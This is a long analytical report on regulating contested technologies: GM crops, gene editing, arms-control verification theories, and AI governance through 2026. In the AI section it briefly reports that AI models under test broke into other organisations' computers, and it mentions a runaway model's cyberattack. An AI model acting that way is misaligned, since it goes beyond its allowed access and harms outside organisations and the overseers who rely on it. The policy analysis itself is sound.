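The world's GM crop area reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026), and China's area, including cotton, grew by 79 percent. In the European Union, only Spain and Portugal still grow MON 810, on roughly 50,000 hectares in 2023. The Union imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year for its livestock, most of it GM. At around 3 tonnes a hectare, growing that much takes some 10 million hectares, about 200 times the area of GM crops on the Union's own farms.

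The damage to European research is fairly clear. In a survey for the European Commission published in 2003, 39 percent of the companies and institutes that replied said they had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. Applications for field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that too few Europeans accepted the technology. Universities still did good basic plant science, but young researchers who wanted to develop crops from it had good reason to leave.

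The loss in harvests is harder to estimate. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and farmers' profits by 68 percent. The gains were larger for insect resistance than for weedkiller tolerance, and larger in developing countries, where farmers often had no other good way to control pests. European farmers already had effective pesticides, and the corn borer that MON 810 kills is a serious problem only in some regions. If the corn borer damaged a fifth of Europe's maize and MON 810 raised yields of that maize by 10 percent, Europe's total maize harvest would grow by 2 percent.

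American experience is also evidence against a large loss. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no sign that GM crops had changed how fast American yields were rising, although they had reduced crop losses where insect damage was high. Better conventional breeding and farming explain most of the growth in yields on both sides of the Atlantic. Weedkiller tolerance, the most common GM trait, mainly saves farmers time and labour.

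The lost environmental benefits may have been more important. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated in 2022 that growing existing GM crops across the European Union would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5 percent of the Union's farm emissions. Much of that reduction depends on the assumption that higher European yields would prevent farmers elsewhere from clearing land.

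Europe's losses were economic and moderate, and did not reduce its power over a rival. It depended on imported soybeans long before anybody modified one, as it discovered when the United States briefly restricted soybean exports in 1973. European investors also own a large share of the technology. In 2018 the German company Bayer bought Monsanto for $63 billion, and BASF bought the seed businesses that regulators made Bayer sell. Europe did lose jobs and skills, because much of the research and almost all the planting take place elsewhere. It limited its losses by importing what it would not grow, which is possible with animal feed because several competing countries sell it.

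Other countries may have lost more than Europe did by restricting GM crops. For years South Africa was the only African country whose farmers could legally plant them, and African and Asian farmers had more to gain from insect resistance than Europeans did. American critics blame Europe for these countries' caution. But local politics and fears also mattered, as they did in Zambia, and nobody has separated their effect from Europe's.

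### Why two markets kept two rulebooks

The political scientist Drezner attributes the stalemate to market size (*The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, an essay based on his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*). He argues that governments with very large markets, by which he means the United States and the European Union, set the rules that others follow. Global rules work if the two agree. If they disagree, each promotes its own standard, and other countries side with one or the other.

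Whether the two governments agree depends on how much each would have to change. Drezner expects change to be hardest in industries that people cannot easily leave, because those people fight hardest to keep the existing rules. A farmer with land and machinery cannot easily switch to another business, and consumers have to eat. American farmers and seed companies had invested in GM crops, while European retailers and campaigners had committed to keeping them off the shelves. The two governments could not find a common rule that both preferred to the dispute.

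This account explains why the WTO ruling had so little effect, but China does not fit it well. China borrowed from both models, imported American crops while refusing to plant similar ones, and held American exporters to its own timetable. In a reply to Drezner, Ann Florini of the National University of Singapore objected that Asian powers would soon help make the rules. The MIR 162 case supports her, but it also supports Drezner's underlying point about market size, since a small importer's rejection of the corn would hardly have affected American farmers.

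Drezner takes each side's preferences largely as given. Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer try to explain those preferences in their book *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), which they summarise in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law* (Opinio Juris, 2010). They argue that interest groups exploited existing differences in institutions and culture, helped by chance events such as the food scandals of the 1990s. They reject the idea that Europeans are simply more cautious than Americans about food or technology. If BSE had appeared ten years later, Europe might have developed a different system. Once the rules existed, companies and agencies built around them, and the rules became hard to change.

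American and European officials tried to reason their way to a common policy. Pollack and Shaffer find that such deliberation works only under restrictive conditions, which were missing in a bitter public fight over who should bear the costs. Governments instead took their arguments to whichever international body was likely to favour them. The United States preferred the WTO, and Europe preferred the negotiations that produced the Cartagena Protocol. The overlapping agreements then gave each side legal grounds for keeping its own policy.

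Markets adjusted somewhat even though the laws did not converge. American farmers avoided new GM crops that they expected Europe and other large customers to reject. In 2004 Monsanto gave up plans to sell a weedkiller-tolerant wheat, partly because American and Canadian growers feared losing exports. *Who Decides and Why?* (2010), an Opinio Juris commentary on the book, also credits international institutions with containing the quarrel well enough to prevent a trade war. This modest success let two of the world's largest trading partners keep incompatible rules for decades without much harm to the rest of their trade.

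### Gene editing

CRISPR, which scientists adapted as an editing tool in 2012, made Europe's process rule harder to defend. It cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell repairs the cut, often with a small change that disables or alters a gene. The finished plant may contain no foreign DNA, and its edit may look exactly like a natural mutation. Inspectors can test a cargo for an inserted bacterial gene, but no test can show whether a change of one or two DNA letters came from a laboratory or from chance.

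In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited organisms fell under the full GM rules. France's highest administrative court had asked whether the law's exemption for plants bred by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals also covered gene editing. The judges limited the exemption to methods with a long record of safe use. A plant with a single chosen mutation therefore needed GM approval before sale, even though plants with thousands of random mutations from the older methods did not.

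The Commission proposed to change this in 2023, and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. The new regulation divides edited plants into two groups, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, which carries the Parliament's announcement. Plants will count as conventional if their changes are limited in number and type and could also have been produced by conventional breeding, once officials verify that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes will stay under the GM rules. The same tests apply to imports.

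At Parliament's insistence, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot join the lighter category, even if their edits are small. Europe has thus moved towards judging the product, but the exception covers the two traits that made GM crops a commercial success in America. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also lists disputes over patents and organic farming among the limits of the reform, and notes that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no pathway of their own. Critics think the law goes much too far, and Inf'OGM (2026) describes it as deregulating the vast majority of the new GM plants.

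The EU regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply until the summer of 2028, while the Commission writes the detailed rules (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). Until then, gene-edited plants still need GM approval in Europe.

The Parliament's lead negotiator, Jessica Polfjärd, defended the law as a choice for competitiveness, food security and innovation. American officials had used similar arguments for 20 years without changing Europe's position on older GM crops. European breeders could argue more easily for edited plants, because many contain no foreign genes and inspectors cannot reliably detect them. Few European interests had yet organised around rules for edited crops, and the reform left the old system for GM crops in place.

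China moved earlier, issuing guidelines in January 2022 for gene-edited plants with no added foreign genes, with simpler safety reviews for lower-risk edits, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, which tracks such rules. The agriculture ministry, which issued the guidelines, granted ten safety certificates in 2023 and 2024 for soybeans, corn, wheat and rice, according to Caixin's *Beijing Backs Gene-Edited Crops in Major High-Tech Farming Push* (2026). One was for a soybean with healthier oil from the Beijing company Qi Biodesign. The US Department of Agriculture exempted the same soybean from its own GM rules in May 2024.

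In its farming plan for 2026–2030, the Chinese government named gene editing a core agricultural technology for the first time. Developers still have to complete field trials, register each variety and obtain permits to produce and sell the seed. The GM rice of 2009 also had safety certificates but never completed the later steps.

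## What studies comparing the cases have found

Historians usually explain each of these rules by its own circumstances, such as a naval budget in Tokyo or a food scandal in Britain. Political scientists have looked for causes that recur across cases. Their theories partly conflict, and each fits at least one case poorly.

### When defence is easier than attack

Robert Jervis argued in his 1978 article on the security dilemma that rivals find restraint easier when defending is easier than attacking and when each side can tell whether the other's weapons are for defence.

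The first condition affects both arms races and crises. If striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis is more likely to become a war. The course of an arms race depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. Suppose one state adds 100 units of arms, and each side then answers the other's latest increase with half as much. The increases run 100, 50, 25 and so on, and never total more than 200. If each side instead has to answer with one and a half times as much, the increases run 100, 150, 225 and so on, and keep growing.

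The second condition matters because governments rarely see themselves as threats. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no country had cause to fear the new NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. Soviet leaders had no reason to believe him. If an alliance's weapons were plainly useless for attack, its rivals would not need such assurances. Even where attack has the advantage, a visible difference between offensive and defensive weapons gives peaceful states some warning of an aggressor's plans.

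Jervis supports his argument with examples from two centuries of diplomacy, which illustrate it but do not test it. The ABM Treaty is an awkward case because it limited a defensive weapon. Jervis answers that nuclear weapons protect a country by threatening retaliation, which missile defences would block. That is reasonable, but it means an analyst has to know a state's strategy before deciding which of its weapons are defensive. Ten years later, Jervis listed the distinction between offence and defence among the problematic concepts in this kind of theory.

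### Treaties that ask for little

By the early 1990s several scholars had reached the more optimistic conclusion that states mostly kept their regulatory treaties, even though hardly anyone punished violations. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that most breaches came from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change, and that consultation and practical help would therefore achieve more than sanctions.

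Downs and colleagues replied in 1996 that the good compliance record came from undemanding treaties, which need little enforcement because states gain almost nothing by cheating. The record is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a treaty that required steep cuts in arms or pollution.

The ban on weather weapons fits this account well, since neither superpower had any that worked reliably. The Soviet biological programme also counts against the Chayeses' view, because a state can't employ tens of thousands of people on forbidden weapons by administrative mistake. It also shows that a treaty can place unequal demands on its members, since the Biological Weapons Convention required a great deal of the Soviet Union and little of the United States.

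The chemical convention is harder to explain because Russia and the United States destroyed enormous stockpiles at great expense without facing a threat of serious punishment. Downs and his colleagues could answer that both countries wanted to be rid of the weapons anyway, and Congress's 1985 order supports this for the United States. But one could say the same of any treaty that states obey, so the argument needs evidence of what each government intended before it signed.

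### Why inspection can be too revealing

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even when a deal could save both of them money, because of the transparency–security trade-off. A state could dispel its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but a visit to check a base for banned missiles may also show the rival how to attack the base.

Their model has two states. One might build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, can offer concessions in a dispute between them, or respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. In each period the first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to work on the weapon. The work costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone knows at once. If it fails, the monitor still notices the attempt with probability τ. The first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

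δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

δ is again the weight a state gives to the next period. S is the total value the two sides preserve by avoiding conflict or an arms race, and so the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off a state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the weapon appears or because the monitor detects the work. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

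In a numerical example (δ = 0.95, S = 5, G = 10, k = 0.1), if a period's work has a 10 percent chance of producing the weapon, the monitor needs only a 9 percent chance of noticing a failed attempt. The required chance of detection rises to 22 percent when the chance of success is 20 percent, and to 63 percent when it is 40 percent. A state with skilled engineers therefore has to accept closer monitoring than one that would take decades to build the weapon. If spies and satellites can provide enough monitoring, the two sides can reach what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspectors or other cooperation.

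An agreement that relies on inspections must also be safe for the state that admits the inspectors. The more the inspectors learn, the better the state that sent them would do in a war, and at some point that state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If it needs a 63 percent chance of detecting violations, but any inspection that gives more than a 40 percent chance would expose the other side's air defences, no treaty can satisfy both states, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

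Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting the weapon. Under perfect monitoring, a state that began to arm would face the same response as it would without a treaty, and both sides would have saved money until then. In the simple repeated game, the prospects for a deal are worse for weapons that bring lasting dominance, partly because the players cannot offer each other concessions.

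### Three tests of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's first test is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, they point out that the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but searching them would have revealed how he protected himself. Almost all the visits that Iraq blocked involved such places. Saddam had reason to fear inspections because the United States had used inspectors to spy on him and was also trying to have him overthrown. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

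Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators proved it after the invasion, at modest cost. But those investigators worked under a military occupation, which gave them more access than any government would accept voluntarily. There is strong evidence that Saddam saw inspectors as a threat to his own safety. The claim that a deal would have prevented the war is less certain, because Washington also wanted him removed from power.

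The second test compares navies with armies and air forces between the world wars. The powers could limit battleships without inspectors, but limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had fallen. A year later the navy's minister worried that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This fear explains Britain's position well, but it explains the failure of the whole disarmament conference less well, since no inspection system could have settled Germany's demand for equality with France.

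Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War talks with later successes. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but by 1972 satellites had improved enough for the two sides to conclude SALT. Talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled in 1983 and succeeded in 1987. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to narrower inspections and to Soviet leaders, who had come to believe that their generals' secrecy mostly protected bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

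Coe and Vaynman chose these settings because they differ in period, weapons and type of government. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure shows that the cases were important, but not how much of the spending a safer method of inspection would have prevented.

### Telling civilian and military technology apart

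Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers of the 1930s could have made land forces easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have accepted such a ban. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how a technology's civilian uses affect the chance of an agreement.

"Dual Use Deception" argues that almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little. It focuses instead on two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly it can be converted. The second is integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about many other products and weapons, while one in a nuclear power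 station learns little about the country's army.

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a platform for one, in modern times. They found 24 and checked the list against arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Several technologies changed category over time, which gives 29 cases:

| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Agreement possible with little or limited inspection. 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
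| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with close inspection. 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | Worst prospects. 5 cases: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

States reached agreements in both of the easiest cases. The only agreement among the five hardest was the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe treat as a flawed exception because nobody could verify compliance. Results were mixed in the six cases at the lower left. For example, governments never limited early firearms or hypersonic vehicles, but such limits were unattractive for other reasons.

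Space technology is their most detailed example, because it moved from the easiest group to the hardest. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident it could recognise an orbiting bomb. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused but found no way to prove it was harmless. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help with verification but could reveal too much about American space systems.

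Vaynman helped develop both theories, but they explain SALT differently. Her work with Coe attributes it to better satellites, while her work with Volpe stresses that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, but by the end of the decade it was putting missiles in silos. Satellites improved within a few years of that change, so SALT alone cannot show which mattered more.

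The two studies also treat aircraft differently. Vaynman and Volpe class military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones, while Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of air limits between the wars partly to the difficulty of telling them apart. How easy it is to distinguish them depends on the date and on what a treaty would limit. A modern fighter is easy to tell from an airliner, but a government in 1932 could quickly turn some airliners into bombers.

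Vaynman and Volpe left out components, support systems and manufacturing methods, so their data exclude machine tools and encryption. They explain that states had little to gain from mutual limits on such things, and that including them would have overstated the support for the theory. That was a fair choice, but it means their results apply to arms control and provide little evidence about supplier controls.

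### Too early and too late

The history of satellites suggests that governments should act before a technology spreads. Rabitz argues that international rules made early are usually weak and those made late change little.

At first, governments disagree about what a new technology will do, and only a few countries have it. Those countries expect to get most of the benefits and want freedom to develop it. The others worry about the risks or want a share of the benefits. These differences shrink as knowledge and equipment spread, so stronger agreements become possible. But lock-in grows at the same time, because companies have built plants, workers have learned skills, and regulators have written procedures around the existing design. Even weak early rules add to lock-in, because later negotiators start from them.

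Rabitz illustrates the early stage with synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. A handful of industrialised countries and China do most of the research, and international bodies have produced little beyond non-binding guidance. His late-stage example is nuclear safety. Reactors now operate in 32 countries, yet even the conventions adopted after Chernobyl mostly made existing practice binding.

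The early nuclear treaties do not fit this pattern. In 1960 and 1963, when the industry was young, governments adopted binding conventions on who would pay for nuclear accidents. The conventions also capped what reactor operators would owe, which suited the industry. The 1967 agreement on weapons in orbit was also binding, and it came only ten years after the first satellite. Early agreement seems possible when the countries that lead in a technology want the rule themselves.

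Rabitz also has to guess what governments would have done without lock-in. He thinks they would have created stronger nuclear safety rules, but governments that resist foreign oversight of old reactors might have resisted it in a new industry too. He presents his two cases as illustrations and allows that outcomes will vary. For example, governments can sometimes reach an ambitious deal by trading concessions on unrelated issues.

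### Upheaval at home

None of these theories explains well why an agreement comes in one year and not five years earlier. Vaynman (2026) looks for the answer in domestic politics. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest makes a country's rival less sure of what it knows about that country. She argues that this uncertainty, which most theories treat as a danger, can also make an agreement possible.

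Suppose a lightly monitored deal is worth 4 to a state if its rival is honest and −6 if the rival cheats. Intrusive inspections subtract 1 from both values but prevent most of the damage from cheating, so the values become 3 and −1.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value with light monitoring | Value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5.0 | −0.6 |
| 60% | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

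If a state thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its rival will cheat, no deal is worth having. If upheaval lowers the estimate to 60 percent, the state still expects cheating, but a deal with inspections becomes worth the risk. Vaynman calls this pathway risking. In the other, hedging, states start out trusting each other enough to rely on an informal understanding. When politics on one side becomes less predictable, they write the understanding down and add light monitoring, such as an exchange of information.

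Vaynman's opening example of risking is the INF Treaty. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including his party's losses in the 1986 elections and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman also uses statistics on arms control agreements and case studies of India and Pakistan and of Israel and Egypt.

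SALT fits less well with Vaynman's claim that political upheaval makes agreements more likely, because by 1972 Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Communist Party for more than seven years and Nixon had been president for more than three. Vaynman claims only that this is true on average, and accepts that states also reach agreements in stable times. Political change is so common that a historian could find some before almost any treaty, so her statistical comparison matters more than the examples. Upheaval can also end restraint, as it did in Japan in the 1930s.

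In her 2019 thesis, Leung studies a different part of domestic politics, the relations between the state, companies and researchers. She covers technologies that have many uses and matter to both the economy and national security. In her model, each technology passes through three phases: it emerges, companies commercialise and spread it, and the industry consolidates while disputes over control grow. The state supports companies and researchers because it needs their products and knowledge. As the technology matures, the state also tries to stop them from passing it to foreign adversaries.

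Leung finds that the model captures much of the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. The dispute over encryption exports fits especially well, because companies wanted foreign customers and researchers wanted to publish. The pause on recombinant DNA is less typical, since the researchers asked for limits on their own work before the government imposed any. All three of her cases are American. She would have needed to give more weight to the public if she had studied Europe, where shoppers and supermarkets did more than any security agency to stop the spread of GM food.

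### Technologies that nobody built

Most of these studies begin with technologies that were developed, but the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects examples of delay and abandonment in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Investors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. By Maas's count, governments considered or started 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

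Maas thinks lists of rejected or abandoned technologies are too short. A rejected proposal may leave only a memo in a closed archive, so it is harder to find than a weapon that was built, which leaves factories, budgets and victims. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when some officials at the time thought it could and decided against it for other reasons.

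Studies can also mistake other decisions for restraint. A government may drop a project because it is dangerous, expensive or unwanted, and publicly give the most flattering reason. Edward Teller's proposed giant hydrogen bomb is a doubtful example of restraint, since it is hard to think of a target that would need it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were both risky and costly, so either reason might have been enough to abandon them. Maas attributes the end of Vietnam-era weather modification to treaties, but the American flights stopped in 1972, five years before the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature.

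To show that a state deliberately held back, a historian would need evidence that the technology looked feasible, that somebody powerful wanted it, and that fear of harm or a legal commitment changed the decision. Sweden's nuclear weapons programme comes fairly close to meeting this standard, though cost also mattered. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate and finds normative concerns decisive in only a few cases. His survey shows that states sometimes leave promising technologies alone, but not how often, because nobody has a list of all the technologies they considered.

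### The cases side by side

The table below scores thirteen rules on the factors these explanations emphasise. The scores are rough judgements of conditions while each rule was in force or under negotiation. "Safety demand" means pressure from a country's own citizens or scientists for protection from the technology.

| Rule | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Military value | Suppliers | Parity | Safety demand | Outcome |
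|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship limits, 1922–36 | Yes | High | Few | Fixed ratio that Japan later rejected | Low | Mostly held |
| Ban on using gas, 1925–45 | Use yes, stocks no | Medium | Several | Only among great powers | Medium | Held only between well-armed enemies |
| Control of bombers and airliners, 1932–34 | Poorly | High | Several | Disputed | High | No agreement |
| International ownership of atomic energy, 1946–49 | Poorly | Very high | One | None | Medium | No agreement |
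| Machine-tool export controls, 1949–94 | Poorly | High | Several | Not sought | Low | Some delay |
| Encryption export controls, to 2000 | Hardly at all | Medium | Many | Not sought | Low | Government gave up |
| American reactor safety rules, since 1954 | Yes | Low | Several | Not needed | High | Held, now loosening |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1968 | Partly | Very high | Few | Unequal by design | Medium | Held for most members |
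| US–Soviet and US–Russian missile limits, 1972–2026 | Mostly | Very high | Two | Rough | Medium | Mostly held, then lapsed |
| Ban on biological weapons, since 1972 | Hardly at all | Disputed | Many | Not sought | Medium | Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, since 1974 | Partly | Low | Several | Not needed | High | Held, then relaxed |
| European rules on GM crops, since 1990 | Yes | None | Few | Not needed | High | Held |
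| Ban on chemical weapons, since 1993 | Stockpiles yes, small laboratories no | Low for nuclear powers | Many | Between the two largest owners | Medium | Declared stockpiles gone, some cheating |

High military value did not by itself prevent agreement. Battleships and long-range missiles were central to their owners' strategies, but rivals could count them and had accepted some balance between their forces. Every rule whose breaches were easy to see lasted more than a decade.

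Demand for safety kept several domestic rules in place through periods of intense competition, but it did much less for reciprocal limits. In 1932 the British public was terrified of bombers, and the disarmament conference still failed. The number of suppliers mattered most for export controls. A few countries could agree on conditions for selling reprocessing plants, but nobody could organise the developers of 805 encryption products.

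These patterns are suggestive, but thirteen cases are too few to separate five possible causes. If each factor were rated only high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and most would have no case. The cases also influenced one another. The same two superpowers negotiated several of the treaties, and inspectors in the 1990s learned from the failures of the 1980s. Researchers who rate the cases also know how each one turned out, so they may rate a technology as easy to monitor because a treaty on it survived.

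The selection of cases is also uneven. They are all well documented, and in each one somebody proposed a rule and the United States had a stake. The published studies have similar limits. Rabitz uses two cases, Leung three from one country, and Coe and Vaynman three settings. Vaynman's catalogue of about 225 agreements is much larger, but it contains only agreements that states reached.

Missing cases could bias the record in either direction. Agreement looks too easy if the record leaves out limits that rivals never tried to negotiate, while restraint looks too rare if it leaves out technologies that governments quietly decided not to build, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

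## Artificial intelligence and the use of these precedents, 2018–2026

In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must take the lead in the core technologies of artificial intelligence (AI). He had said much the same about genetically modified crops five years earlier. The US Department of Defense also drew up an AI strategy in 2018. AI has more uses than the earlier technologies that rival states tried to limit. The same program can draft a contract, look for flaws in a bank's software or help plan an air raid.

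Companies train the most capable systems, known as frontier models, with a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, as it processes vast amounts of text and other data. Training can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Programs and data are easy to copy, so governments that want to control the technology have concentrated on the chips.

### Chip controls

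In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them, and it rarely granted one. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made a modified chip for China, the H800, which it could sell legally until the United States tightened the rule in October 2023.

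American policy then alternated between tightening and loosening. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H800 but not Nvidia's best chip. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the new restrictions also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

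Officials can check licences and declared shipments fairly well, but resale and rental are harder to track. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give two examples in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted chips were going. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of this part of their paper. A buyer who can rent a chip abroad doesn't need to smuggle it, so the November rule targeted one of the easiest ways around the controls.

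### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was easy to make because neither government is known to have wanted anything else. Neither can verify that the other is complying, because it cannot inspect the other's command system.

Xi visited Washington in September 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions, which are nearly identical, though the Chinese one uses the ordinary term. Both promised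 another exchange by the end of November.

CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the AI safety channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, Chinese state television had asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to start by defining such a threat, but the September announcements contained no definition.

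Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, rather than as arms control. They include no verification and do not limit what either country can develop. They could still help in a crisis if a government is willing to report its own embarrassing accident. After Chernobyl, neighbouring countries could detect the fallout themselves, which gave a government reason to admit the accident early. But the victim of a cyberattack by a runaway AI model might notice the damage without knowing whose model caused it.

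Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. As he described it, the agreement does not define a major operation or involvement. An officer who approves a computer's list of fifty targets in a minute would count as involved, as would one who studies a single target for an hour. Satellite images of a missile launch also cannot show who made the decision to fire.

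### Rules for American companies

On 29 September, three days after Xi flew home, Trump and six American technology companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

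1. Monitoring of each model during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The outside auditor is the most useful part, because someone outside the company would look at the evidence. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord sets no penalty if the board does nothing.

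The companies had reason to accept some scrutiny. In July OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Both companies endorsed the letter, but neither formally paused its work beyond a short halt to strengthen its safeguards.

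The Trump administration had also built what the Center for American Progress calls a secret, de facto licensing system. It grew out of a 2 June executive order for a "voluntary framework", whose terms the government has not published. Officials used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework exempts Chinese models that anyone can download, so the administration, which had campaigned against AI regulation, came to restrict American models more tightly than Chinese ones. Illinois has gone further in public, with a law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

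| Measure | Whom it covers | Legal force | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, since 2022 | Sellers of chips and equipment, and some data centres abroad | Law | Declared shipments, but resale and rental only in part |
| Statement on nuclear command, 2024 | Both governments | None | Nothing |
| Framework for releasing new models, June 2026 | American AI companies | Voluntary in name | Very little, because the terms are secret |
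| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | None | Whether officials meet, but not what they hold back |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | None | Whatever the companies or their auditors publish |
| Agreement on military decisions, November 2026 | Both governments | None | Nothing |

### Does regulation forfeit the race?

On 8 September 2026 Bessent rejected a pause in AI development: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." American politicians and companies have made similar arguments against much milder rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, partly on the ground that state laws would help China win. The ban did not become law.

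The legal scholar Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this reasoning depends on three false assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules noticeably slow development, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than careless development takes away.

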